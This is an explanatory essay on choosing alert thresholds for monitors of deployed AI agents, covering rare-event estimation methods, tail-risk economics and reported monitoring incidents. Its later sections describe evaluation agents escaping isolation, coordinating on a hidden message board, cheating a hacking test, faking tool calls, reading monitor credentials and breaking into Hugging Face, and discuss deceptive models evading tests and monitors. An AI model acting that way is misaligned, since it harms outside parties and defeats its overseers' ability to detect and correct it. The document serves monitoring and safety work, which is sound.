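These estimates keep the prompt fixed and vary only the reply, at random. Angell and colleagues tested five small public models, trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Estimates from the altered models generally agreed with these large samples and used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

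The agreement supports estimates down to about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no harmful replies, and the comparison left out requests for which the large sample contained none. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller values, including one of 5 in a trillion, but no large sample could confirm them.

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, provided the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. A single estimate can still be badly wrong if the altered model produces one kind of harmful reply less often than the original does. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's replies is harmful, and half of these are of a kind that the altered model produces only once in 100,000 replies. A sample of 500 replies from the altered model will almost certainly contain none of this kind, and the estimate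 will be about half the true rate. About one sample in 200 will contain one such reply. It will have a weight of 5, because the original model produces this kind five times as often, and it will push the estimate to around 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

An estimate for one fixed prompt is a poor guide to other prompts, even ones with nearly the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to get round the tested model's refusals. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one model's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording most likely to produce one. The operator therefore needs to know which wordings people use and how often.

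An operator who has estimates for many prompts can use them to forecast the worst case among new ones. Angell and colleagues did this with reworded requests, using 30% for evaluation and 70% for checking, and the forecasts were accurate. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both sets. Their method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. They tested it on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

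### Rare events that nobody can find

Importance sampling has to produce examples of the behaviour, so it fails if nobody can find what triggers it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies whether the behaviour's probability can be estimated from a model's internals, without any examples.

Wu and Hilton's test reverses Angell and colleagues' setup. The input is random, and the model always outputs its most likely next token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. The aim is to estimate how often that output is one particular token, the target. Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two and four layers and eight artificial kinds of input, such as strings of random English words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then selected targets with probabilities between 1 in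 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times per target, too few to see most targets even once.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target and use importance sampling to correct for the bias this introduces. Two others extrapolate from the model's activations. The simpler of these measures the gap between the target token and the model's top-ranked token on each input, then fits a normal distribution to those gaps. It barely beat a method that gives the same estimate for every target, which is more evidence against using a normal distribution to estimate the probability of rare events.

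The other activation method splits the model's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It treats the parts as independent and pairs the first part of each sample with the second part of every sample. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. For example, if the target appears only when both parts reach a level that each reaches once in 10,000 inputs, independence implies a probability of 1 in 100 million, which is too low to measure without the artificial samples.

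*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a later study of the same problem, points out that being uncorrelated is a weaker condition than being independent. If the two parts in the example always became extreme together, the true probability would be 1 in 10,000, and the estimate would be 10,000 times too low. Uncorrelated parts would be independent if the activations followed a joint normal distribution, but the activations need not follow one.

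Both search methods were more accurate than both activation methods. Wu and Hilton nevertheless argue for more work on activations. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output can't feasibly be traced back to its input. A search for an input with a particular hash would fail, and importance sampling would then estimate the probability at zero. Someone who understood the function could treat its output as random and calculate the probability correctly. A deceptive model could pose a similar problem if it behaved well in tests and misbehaved only after some sign of real deployment that testers couldn't reproduce.

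Their second reason concerns training. Developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of misbehaving. If the estimate comes from a search method, this means finding bad cases and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate based on activations could reduce misbehaviour even where nobody has found an example.

So far this is a case for more research, because the method that needs no examples came third of four in its first test. The test covered probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, far below those in the other studies, but only for single tokens, tiny models and inputs whose tokens are independent of one another. Harmful behaviour by an agent may take hundreds of steps, and nobody can write down the exact distribution of what users will ask.

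### Reaching a severe event in steps

Another way to reach a rare event is to split it into a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this with RARETRAP, a method for behaviour that varies in severity, such as the length of a reply. It works as follows:

1. Generate a set of random prompts and measure the severity of each reply.
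2. Find the severity that a fixed share of the replies reach, and keep the prompts that reached it.
3. Make small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the new reply is still at least that severe, until the set is full again.
4. Repeat from the second step with the new set until it includes replies at the target severity.

The estimate is the product of the share of prompts kept in each round and the share that reach the target at the end. If each round keeps one in ten, and 20% of the prompts reach the target after three rounds, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Each further round makes it possible to estimate behaviour ten times rarer with one more set of prompts, whereas direct sampling would need ten times as many prompts. However, the errors from all the rounds accumulate.

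The procedure requires only sending prompts and reading replies, so it works on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues applied it to ten public models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. They studied replies that run too long and replies that repeat themselves, both of which waste computing power, but tested the two commercial models only for overlong replies.

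Only the prompt is random, because the models always give their most likely reply. RARETRAP draws random numbers and converts them into tokens using the internal vocabulary map of a separate language model. This gives an exact distribution of prompts that anyone can reproduce, but the tokens need not resemble what people write. Using a different model for the conversion changes the distribution and the probability of the behaviour. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

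The steps also depend on intermediate levels of severity. The procedure can reach very long replies through progressively longer ones. But if an agent either copies its own weights to another server or does nothing unusual, there may be no partial version to condition on. A monitor's score could supply the intermediate levels, but the search would then find prompts that the monitor scores as suspicious and could miss harm that it scores low.

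### From an estimated rate to a threshold

The operator has to convert these estimates to the alarm unit before using them. If a behaviour is forecast to occur in 1 in 200,000 messages and each session has ten messages, it will occur in at most 1 in 20,000 sessions, and in fewer if several cases fall in the same session. For an estimate about a single prompt, the operator also has to multiply by the share of sessions that contain that prompt. A RARETRAP probability can't be converted this way, because its prompts are not a sample of what users send.

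If review capacity fixes the false-alarm rate, the base rate doesn't change the threshold. It does help the operator judge whether more reviewers would be worthwhile. In terms of the loss formula given earlier, lowering the threshold reduces the total loss if

π × (rise in detection rate) × c₂ > (1 − π) × (rise in false-alarm rate) × c₁

where c₁ is the cost of a false alarm and c₂ the cost of a miss. Take the version of the example service with an exponential tail, and suppose that lowering the threshold from 20 to 15 raises the detection rate from 60% to 80%. False alarms increase from 100 to 1,000 a day.

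| Harmful sessions per million | Extra harmful sessions caught | Extra false alarms for each one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in 500 days | 450,000 |
| 0.5 | one in 10 days | 9,000 |
| 1 | one in 5 days | 4,500 |
| 3 | three in 5 days | 1,500 |

Suppose the operator has examined a million sessions with a slow monitor that would recognise any case, and has found none. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 per million. A single best estimate is harder to justify. Williams and colleagues avoid estimates of zero by adding half a case to every count, which would give about 0.5 per million here, but the true rate could easily be 0.01 per million. If catching one case justifies 5,000 false alarms, the lower threshold is worthwhile at 3 per million but not at 0.5 per million. An operator who assumed the rate was zero because no cases had been found would conclude that no false alarms were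 justified.

An error in the forecast changes the number of false alarms per catch by the same factor. If the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the true figure is 3,000 or 6,750 instead of 4,500, which may not affect the decision. If the forecast is too low by a factor of 21, as it was for calculator hacking, the true figure is about 214, and the operator could reject a threshold that was well worth using.

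The threshold can also affect the estimate of the rate π. If the operator estimates π from confirmed alerts, raising the threshold lowers the detection rate d, which raises the bound 3/(nd). If d falls from 60% to 30%, the same number of days without a confirmed case is compatible with twice as many harmful sessions. Reading a random sample of sessions avoids this problem, because the sample doesn't depend on the threshold.

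## Choosing a threshold when the harm could be catastrophic

If each review costs $50, an operator who accepts 5,000 false alarms to catch one harmful session is in effect paying $250,000 to catch it. The threshold depends on how much the operator should be willing to pay, and nobody knows that amount when the harm could be catastrophic.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a session has probability p of being harmful, a review costs c, and reviewing a harmful session averts a loss of L. A review then saves pL on average, so it is worth its cost when

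p > c/L

If a review costs $50 and a harmful session would cause a $10 million loss, a session is worth reviewing when the probability that it is harmful is at least 5 in a million. For a rare behaviour, that probability is roughly the base rate multiplied by the ratio of the score's frequency among harmful sessions to its frequency among harmless ones. At a base rate of 1 in a million, the operator should therefore review sessions whose scores are at least five times as common among harmful sessions as among harmless ones.

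If the loss is $100 million, the cut-off falls to 0.5 in a million, which is below the base rate, so even a session picked at random is worth reviewing. Unless low scores are good evidence that a session is harmless, the operator should review all million sessions, at $50 million a day. Few companies could do this, but a $100 million loss every day would cost twice as much.

L is the loss a review averts, which can be much smaller than the harm. If reviewers recognise 83% of harmful sessions and reach only half of those in time, L for a $10 million harm is about $4.2 million, and the cut-off rises to 12 in a million. L should also include losses to other people. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a threshold based only on its own losses will be too high for harm that falls mostly on others.

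Uncertainty about severity makes the cut-off uncertain by the same factor. If the loss averted could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, the cut-off could be anywhere from 50 in a million to 0.05 in a million. How far this moves the threshold depends on how the scores are distributed. In the version of the example service with an exponential tail, if harmful sessions have scores spread evenly between 10 and 50, a loss of about $92,000 justifies a threshold of 20, with 100 false alarms a day. Each tenfold increase in the loss lowers the threshold by 5 and multiplies the false alarms by ten, until the threshold reaches 10 and catches every harmful session.

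When losses vary from case to case, L is their average. If 99% of harmful sessions cost $1 million and 1% cost $10 billion, the average is $101 million, and the rare cases account for 99% of it. A better estimate of the usual loss would therefore help the operator far less than knowing whether the share of $10 billion cases is 1% or 0.1%.

### When the average loss is infinite

Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite average. Suppose losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with exponent γ. If γ is 1 or less, the average is infinite and c/L is zero, so the operator should review every session at any price. The same reasoning would justify paying any price for any other measure that slightly reduced the risk, so the rule can't help the operator choose between measures.

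Real losses have some limit, and a cap makes the average finite. But the average may then depend mainly on the cap.

| γ | Average loss with a cap of $1 trillion | Average loss with a cap of $100 trillion | Review cut-off, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | 17 with either cap |
| 1 | $15 million | $19 million | 3.4 or 2.6 |
| 0.5 | $2.0 billion | $20 billion | 0.025 or 0.0025 |

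Past losses may not reveal this risk. At γ = 0.5, half of all losses are below $4 million, and only one in 1,000 exceeds $1 trillion. The average of 30 past losses would usually be far below $2 billion.

### Weitzman's argument and Nordhaus's reply

Economists have argued about the same problem in climate policy. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, claimed that unknown tails can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He called the result the dismal theorem. It has four main premises:

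1. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes spread, so people must estimate the spread from a finite amount of data. Even if outcomes are normally distributed for any given spread, uncertainty about the spread turns the forecast into a Student t distribution, which has a power-law tail.
2. Prior knowledge doesn't rule out very large spreads. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law.
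3. The losses have no known limit, so consumption could fall almost to zero.
4. As consumption approaches zero, the value of a little more consumption rises without limit.

In Weitzman's model, the logarithm of consumption has a power-law tail. As disasters get larger on this scale, their probability falls only as a power of their size, while the value of extra consumption grows exponentially. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and society should give up almost everything to secure it.

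Weitzman instead made the answer finite by assuming a price for the end of civilisation, much as economists put a value on preventing a death. The answer depends heavily on that price. If the catastrophe has a probability of 0.5% and the price is 1,000 times consumption, society should pay up to 83% of its consumption to prevent it. At a price of 100 times consumption, the same formula gives 33%. He included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes, but he thought climate change was more worrying than any of them.

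In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected most strongly to the premises about unlimited losses and unlimited value. A society that accepted them would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision, but real societies don't behave like that.

He also argued that a heavy tail makes the expected value infinite only if it is heavy enough relative to people's risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption gains value as people get poorer. At a risk aversion of 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. In his simplified version, the expected value is infinite only if risk aversion exceeds one plus the tail exponent. He estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and got 4.22 for falls of more than 15% and 2.36 for falls of more than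 70%. He concluded that the tail wasn't heavy enough to make the expected value infinite.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. His condition defines the exponent from the probability density of consumption, but his estimates come from the cumulative distribution, which gives an exponent one higher for the same tail. With that corrected, a risk aversion of 2.36 would be enough for the most extreme falls. That is within the usual range in economics, which Pindyck (2010) gives as 1.5 to 4 in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. The estimate of 2.36 is also uncertain, with a standard error of at least 0.75, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

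Pindyck rejected the premise that the value of extra consumption can rise without limit. If that value has a maximum, the expected benefit of prevention is finite, and a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one. He compared two distributions of future warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The heavy-tailed one gave a 4.1% chance of exceeding 10°C and the thin-tailed one 0.67%. But if the value of extra consumption stopped rising before warming reached nearly 10°C, prevention had a larger expected benefit under the thin-tailed distribution, because it put more probability on moderate warming.

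In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman had answered an earlier critique by Nordhaus. He agreed that a cap removes the infinity, but argued that the result then depends on details of the cap that nobody can justify. In the table above, the result depends on the cap at γ = 0.5 but hardly at all at γ = 1.5.

Nordhaus proposed a test that can separate these cases. A planner deciding how far from a fault line people may build could calculate the best distance when considering earthquakes expected once in 100 years, then once in 1,000 years, and so on. If the distance levels off, the planner can use it, but if it keeps growing, there is no best distance. A monitor's operator can run the same test by repeatedly raising the cap on the loss and recalculating the threshold.

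He also pointed out that the worst outcomes don't affect the choice of policy if no available policy can prevent them. An operator setting an alert threshold would therefore exclude from L any catastrophe that a review couldn't stop. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies, so the operator has to run the test for each kind of harm.

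### A model of sudden AI damage

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a model in which damage from AI can have a heavy tail. A control parameter, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system, varies at random. Below a critical level, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a harmful state, and in the main example

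loss ∝ (distance past the critical level)^b

where b depends on how the jump grows and how it translates into damage.

If the distance has a power-law tail with exponent γ, the loss has a power-law tail with exponent γ/b, and the average loss is infinite when γ is at most b. If the distance has an exponential tail and b is 1, the loss also has an exponential tail, so its average is finite. Whether the average loss is infinite therefore depends on assumptions about the control parameter and b.

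Perrier's theorem is meant to show that limiting the chance of crossing the critical level is nearly the same as limiting the chance of an extreme loss. It requires the distance past that level needed for a loss above y to shrink to zero as y grows, but in the formula Perrier derives later, the distance grows. If it did shrink, the chance of a loss above y would level off above zero, which means there would be a fixed chance of an unlimited loss. The weaker claim that the chance of a crossing is an upper limit on the chance of a large loss still holds, because a large loss can't occur without a crossing.

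Perrier describes the model as a toy, doesn't fit it to data, and leaves open what the control parameter would be in a real system, so an operator can't use it to estimate severity.

### Choosing without an average loss

The Neyman–Pearson approach caps the false-alarm rate and maximises the detection rate within that limit. The best method is to rank sessions by the ratio of how common their scores are among harmful sessions to how common they are among harmless ones, and to raise alerts from the highest ratio down until the false-alarm budget runs out. If the ratio always rises with the score, this is the same method the example service has used so far, which sets the threshold from α and the benign distribution alone.

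That makes the approach practical for a service with 100 reviews a day, but the budget still implies a price for each miss. In the exponential version, an operator who keeps the threshold at 20 acts as if a miss cost about $92,000, whether the monitor is meant to detect deleted files or help with a biological weapon. The approach also gives a threshold when the best possible detection rate is 1%, and that threshold is practically useless even though it is optimal within the budget.

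A more cautious operator can choose the threshold with the lowest worst-case expected cost, meaning the highest expected cost over all the distributions that fit the data. This requires limits on the base rate, the loss and the scores of harmful sessions. If nothing limits the loss, the operator ends up reviewing everything. If nothing limits the scores, harmful sessions could all fall below any threshold, so the only options left are to review every session or none. With one harmful session a day, reviewing none is cheaper if the loss is $10 million, but reviewing all is cheaper if it is $100 million.

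The limits can be useless even when they come from plenty of data. Ahn and colleagues consider an analyst who has estimated a small probability to within 10%, with 95% confidence. In the worst case, the analyst has to assume that the event is certain if the estimate is wrong, and there is a 5% chance of that. A rate of 1 in a million then becomes about 5%, or 50,000 harmful sessions a day on the example service. Ahn and colleagues recommend allowing a chance of error no larger than roughly the probability itself. By their formula, reducing the chance of error from 5% to 1 in a million takes about four times as many observations. The cautious estimate then falls to 2.1 in a million.

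Minimax regret is less extreme. The regret of a threshold is how much more it costs than the best threshold for the true state of affairs. The operator chooses the threshold whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the exponential version with one harmful session a day, suppose the loss could be either $100,000 or $5 million. The costs in the table include reviews of false alarms and losses from missed sessions.

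| Alert threshold | Daily cost if the loss is $100,000 | Daily cost if the loss is $5 million | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $30,000 | $1,255,000 | $755,000 |
| 15 | $62,500 | $675,000 | $175,000 |
| 10 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $470,000 |

An operator who looks only at the worst case chooses a threshold of 10, while one who minimises regret chooses 15. Minimising regret requires a range of possible losses but not their probabilities, and the result depends on the top of that range. If the loss could be $50 million, the regret criterion also leads to 10, and with no upper limit it fails in the same way as the worst-case criterion. Adding another threshold to the table could also change the ranking of the existing ones, because regret is measured against the best option available.

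### Designs that make the choice easier

An operator can avoid some of these difficulties by setting separate thresholds for different harms and responding to most alerts with something that takes less effort than a human review.

Separate thresholds require a separate score for each type of harm. The false alarms then add up, so twelve types with 100 false alarms a day each would need 1,200 reviews a day. Pindyck makes the same point about catastrophes. If preventing each of twelve catastrophes were worth 10% of national income on its own, preventing them all would cost 120%. The types of harm therefore have to share one limit on false alarms. If their scores follow the same pattern as in the exponential version, the best division gives each type false alarms in proportion to its expected loss, which is its frequency multiplied by the loss averted.

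A second, more careful model can cheaply check flagged sessions before they reach staff. With a threshold of 10, the monitor would send it 10,000 harmless sessions a day, which would cost $1,000 at 10 cents each. If the second model passed on 1% of the harmless sessions and 90% of the harmful ones, staff would still get 100 false alarms a day, but the detection rate would be 90% instead of the 75% that a threshold of 20 gives. The 1% rate must be measured on sessions that the first monitor has already flagged, because both models may flag the same harmless sessions, such as a student taking apart old malware. If the second model passed on 10% of the harmless sessions it received, staff would get 1,000 false alarms a day.

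**Pausing instead of shutting down.** The cost of a false alarm depends on what the alert does. If the harm would be a $10 million loss, a shutdown that destroys $1,000 of a customer's work is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above 100 in a million. A pause that costs the customer $2 in delay is worthwhile above 0.2 in a million.

In his reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman accepted that waiting to learn and then correcting course makes sense when the effects are easy to reverse. He doubted that this applied to the climate, because about 70% of carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there after ten years and 20% after a thousand. An AI agent's work is often easier to stop in time, provided the pause comes before an irreversible step such as sending a payment or deleting a backup. But staff who can review 100 sessions a day can't clear 10,000 pauses. An automatic check would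 have to release most of them, because releasing them after a fixed time would let a harmful session continue.

The operator can also write fixed rules for actions that should raise an alert at any score, such as an agent trying to switch off its monitor or copy a model's weights to an outside server. These rules don't depend on the tail of the score distribution, so they still work if the monitor gives an unfamiliar attack a low score. Their false-alarm rate depends on how often people do the same thing legitimately. If engineers copy weights for good reasons 30 times a day, the rule takes up 30 of the 100 reviews. A rule also covers only actions that someone has thought of and that the software can recognise.

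### Estimating detection without real cases

The operator can estimate the detection rate for a behaviour that has never occurred by having testers write or act out harmful sessions and counting how many score above the threshold. If the monitor catches 45 of 60, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 85%. But suppose the 60 sessions contain ten from each of six kinds of attack, and the monitor catches all of four kinds, half of the fifth and none of the sixth. If the real attack resembles the sixth, the monitor will probably miss it. The operator should therefore report the detection rate for each kind separately and include some kinds that the monitor's designers haven't seen.

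Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives three reasons why searching for bad behaviour and training it away can fail. Users may try things that the testers didn't consider, or search for failures with more resources than the testers had. An intelligent system may also behave well when it suspects it is in training. The same problems affect staged tests of a monitor. Staged sessions may also share some giveaway, such as unusually blunt wording, that makes them easier to catch than real ones.

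Random audits avoid unrealistic examples because reviewers read real sessions, chosen regardless of score. But they are extremely slow to find rare behaviour. If one harmful session occurs each day and staff audit 1,000 of the 1,000,000 daily sessions, they will find a harmful one about every 1,000 days, assuming they recognise every one they read. At $50 a session, each find costs about $50 million. If the monitor misses a quarter of harmful sessions, the audits will find a missed one about every 11 years. A year of audits with no cases is still compatible with about eight harmful sessions a day.

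Auditing just below the threshold, as banks do, finds missed harmful sessions faster if they score in that range. In the exponential version, reading a tenth of the roughly 9,900 sessions that score between 10 and 20 each day would find a missed harmful one about every 40 days.

### Setting the example service's thresholds

The steps below use the exponential version, with a separate score for each of two types of harm. Benign sessions have the same distribution on both scores, and harmful sessions of each type have scores spread evenly between 10 and 50.

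1. **List the harms, their frequency and the loss a review would avert.** An agent deletes a customer's data about once a day, at a loss of $100,000. About once in 1,000 days, an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, at a loss of $1 billion. The second figure is little more than a guess.
2. **Reserve some reviews.** Of the 100 reviews a day, ten go to fixed rules and ten to random audits. Ten audits a day are far too few to find either harm, but within a year they would probably reveal any unexpected problem affecting more than about one session in 1,200. That leaves 80 reviews for alerts based on scores.
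3. **Work out what the expected-cost rule would justify.** At $50 a review, this comes to about 1,200 reviews a day.
4. **Fit the thresholds to the staff available.** The 80 reviews are divided in proportion to expected loss, which is ten times higher for break-ins.

| | Deleted data | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold under the expected-cost rule | 19.8 | 14.8 |
| False alarms a day at that threshold | 109 | 1,090 |
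| Threshold with 80 reviews | 25.7 | 20.7 |
| False alarms a day at that threshold | 7 | 73 |
| Detection rate with 80 reviews | 61% | 73% |

5. **Set the thresholds from real harmless scores.** In five days, about 36 harmless sessions score above the threshold for deleted data and about 360 above the one for break-ins. If the sessions are independent, the false-alarm rates are accurate to about 17% and 5%.
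6. **Add the cheap check and the pause.** For break-ins, the monitor sends every session that scores above 10 to the second model, which passes on the 73 most suspicious. If it still catches 90% of staged break-ins, the detection rate rises from 73% to 90% for an extra $1,000 a day. Sessions that reach the staff stay paused until somebody has read them.
7. **Repeat the calculation with a larger loss.** If a break-in costs $10 billion, the expected-cost rule justifies 10,000 reviews a day for break-ins alone. But with 80 reviews and no second check, the threshold for break-ins moves only from 20.7 to 20.5, because break-ins already had most of the reviews. The threshold for deleted data rises from 25.7 to 30.5, and its detection rate falls to 49%.

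When the number of reviewers is fixed, uncertainty about the worst loss has little effect on the threshold for the most serious harm. It has a much larger effect on how many reviewers the operator should hire and how much attention is left for lesser harms. If the justified spending keeps rising as the assumed loss grows, the operator cannot solve the problem by choosing a threshold. There is then a stronger case for preventing the dangerous action altogether, for example by requiring a person to approve each connection the agent makes to an outside network.

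## What monitoring of deployed AI systems has shown

Companies that monitor real AI agents publish much less about their monitoring than the example service's operator would know about its own scores. But OpenAI and Anthropic have released some figures on alerts and errors, and an intrusion by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 shows what staff did when alerts went off.

### A monitor with no alerts at the highest level

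In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal AI coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, it had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

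A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which is light compared with the load at a security operations centre. If we cautiously take "tens of millions" as 10 million and count each conversation as one trajectory, the alert rate was about 1 in 10,000, the same as the example service's α. The total mixes staged tests, real misbehaviour and false alarms, so this isn't a false-alarm rate.

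Finding no cases in 10 million trajectories gives a 95% upper bound on their rate of about 3 in 10 million, by the rule of three. This bound covers only behaviour that the monitor would recognise and rate at the highest severity level. A scheming agent has a reason to hide its behaviour, so the monitor's detection rate is especially uncertain at that level.

OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. With 95% confidence, ten such reports would support a detection rate of at least 74%, and a hundred would support at least 97%. But employees report what they notice, so this check mostly covers conspicuous cases.

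The trajectories also came only from internal coding by the models in use at the time. The intrusion four months later involved a different model doing a different kind of work, which OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover.

### Alerts before and during the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and it meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Instead, agents left messages for one another on an internal server, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test.

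The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes several earlier signals.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July alert were still unaware of the message board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
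| 5 July | A monitoring alert followed the failure of the server that agents were using | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The 19 July alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the chain of events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore discovered its role through a separate set of actions, on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

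A lower alert threshold would not have helped in May or June. In May, people saw the behaviour themselves. In June, the tool raised an alert two weeks before the intrusion, and responders correctly traced it to its source, including the improvised message board. More alerts of the same kind would have gone to staff who already knew the main facts and had decided to let the run continue.

OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons. They may have seen the alert as a benign trigger, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The test would explain attacks on its targets, but not scanning of OpenAI's own network. Stopping a test also costs much less than shutting down a service with customers. If a pause had cost $100,000 in delayed work, the expected-cost rule would have justified it if it had a 1% chance of preventing a $10 million loss.

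The main failure between 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, and the end of the intrusion was coverage. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding. They did not run on these evaluations, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its findings. The security tool may have been running in those days, and a more sensitive setting might have caught something. Neither point is clear from OpenAI's account, so a threshold could have contributed to the delay.

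Because so many agents were involved, an alert threshold is a less likely explanation for a failure to notice anything. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). If a monitor had read all 700 transcripts with only a 1% chance of detecting each attacker, and its misses were independent, it would have had a 99.9% chance of raising at least one alert. The true chance could be much lower, because agents built on the same model may all escape a monitor for the same reason. Still, a monitor that misses most individual agents can catch a large group, provided the monitor is running and someone responds to its alerts.

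The alarm unit matters because, on the same figures, a monitor that caught every attacker would have produced about 700 alerts for one incident. Without software to group them, staff might have judged hundreds of sessions separately and missed that the agents were working together.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, if they are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders in June had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert counted as severe enough.

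This rule changes the default response without necessarily changing any threshold. How much work it disrupts depends on how many false alerts take more than 30 minutes to disprove, and OpenAI gives no figure for that. If false alerts often stop valuable work, staff will be under pressure to raise the threshold or to declare alerts false too quickly.

### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

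OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' activity, partly because its classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym replies as unsafe. ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, though, so these classifiers would probably also flag an agent that only did its assigned task. They could stop a customer from running such a session, but staff running an authorised hacking test could learn little from them about which agents had gone beyond their task.

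Auto-review, a mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, is closer to what the staff needed. It uses a second model to check actions that require extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions it would have flagged in the same runs. Without that number, the result doesn't show whether Auto-review can distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones, because flagging every action would have caught at least as many dangerous ones.

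OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, while investigating, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, the incident is no longer an independent test of it, just as a calibration sample is no longer independent once engineers have used it to adjust the monitor. The June alert also came far more than a day before the intrusion, so an earlier page would have prevented the intrusion only if staff had responded differently.

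OpenAI also found, in preliminary experiments, that Codex's production software and instructions could cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. Lowering the base rate this way may help more than any improvement in detection, but the experiments don't show that a monitor would catch the remaining cases.

METR did not check these claims. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour, none of which asked how well the safeguards worked. However, they thought the cybersecurity classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

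METR also found a problem for any monitor that reads transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool calls, in which the command shown was not the one that ran. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents had to set them up in ways that appeared in the transcript. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. But METR found the fakes in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, so the two accounts may refer to different logs or count different things as tampering.

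The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which is encouraging for chain-of-thought monitoring. But METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and the model missed at least one agent that investigators knew had faked a tool call. The results also depended on the criterion. Under a narrow one, at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser estimates that included some other kinds of tampering were around 50%.

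Agents can also target the monitoring tool itself. The Next Web reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If agents used such credentials to switch off a tool or change its settings, a day without alerts would not be evidence of safety.

### Error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

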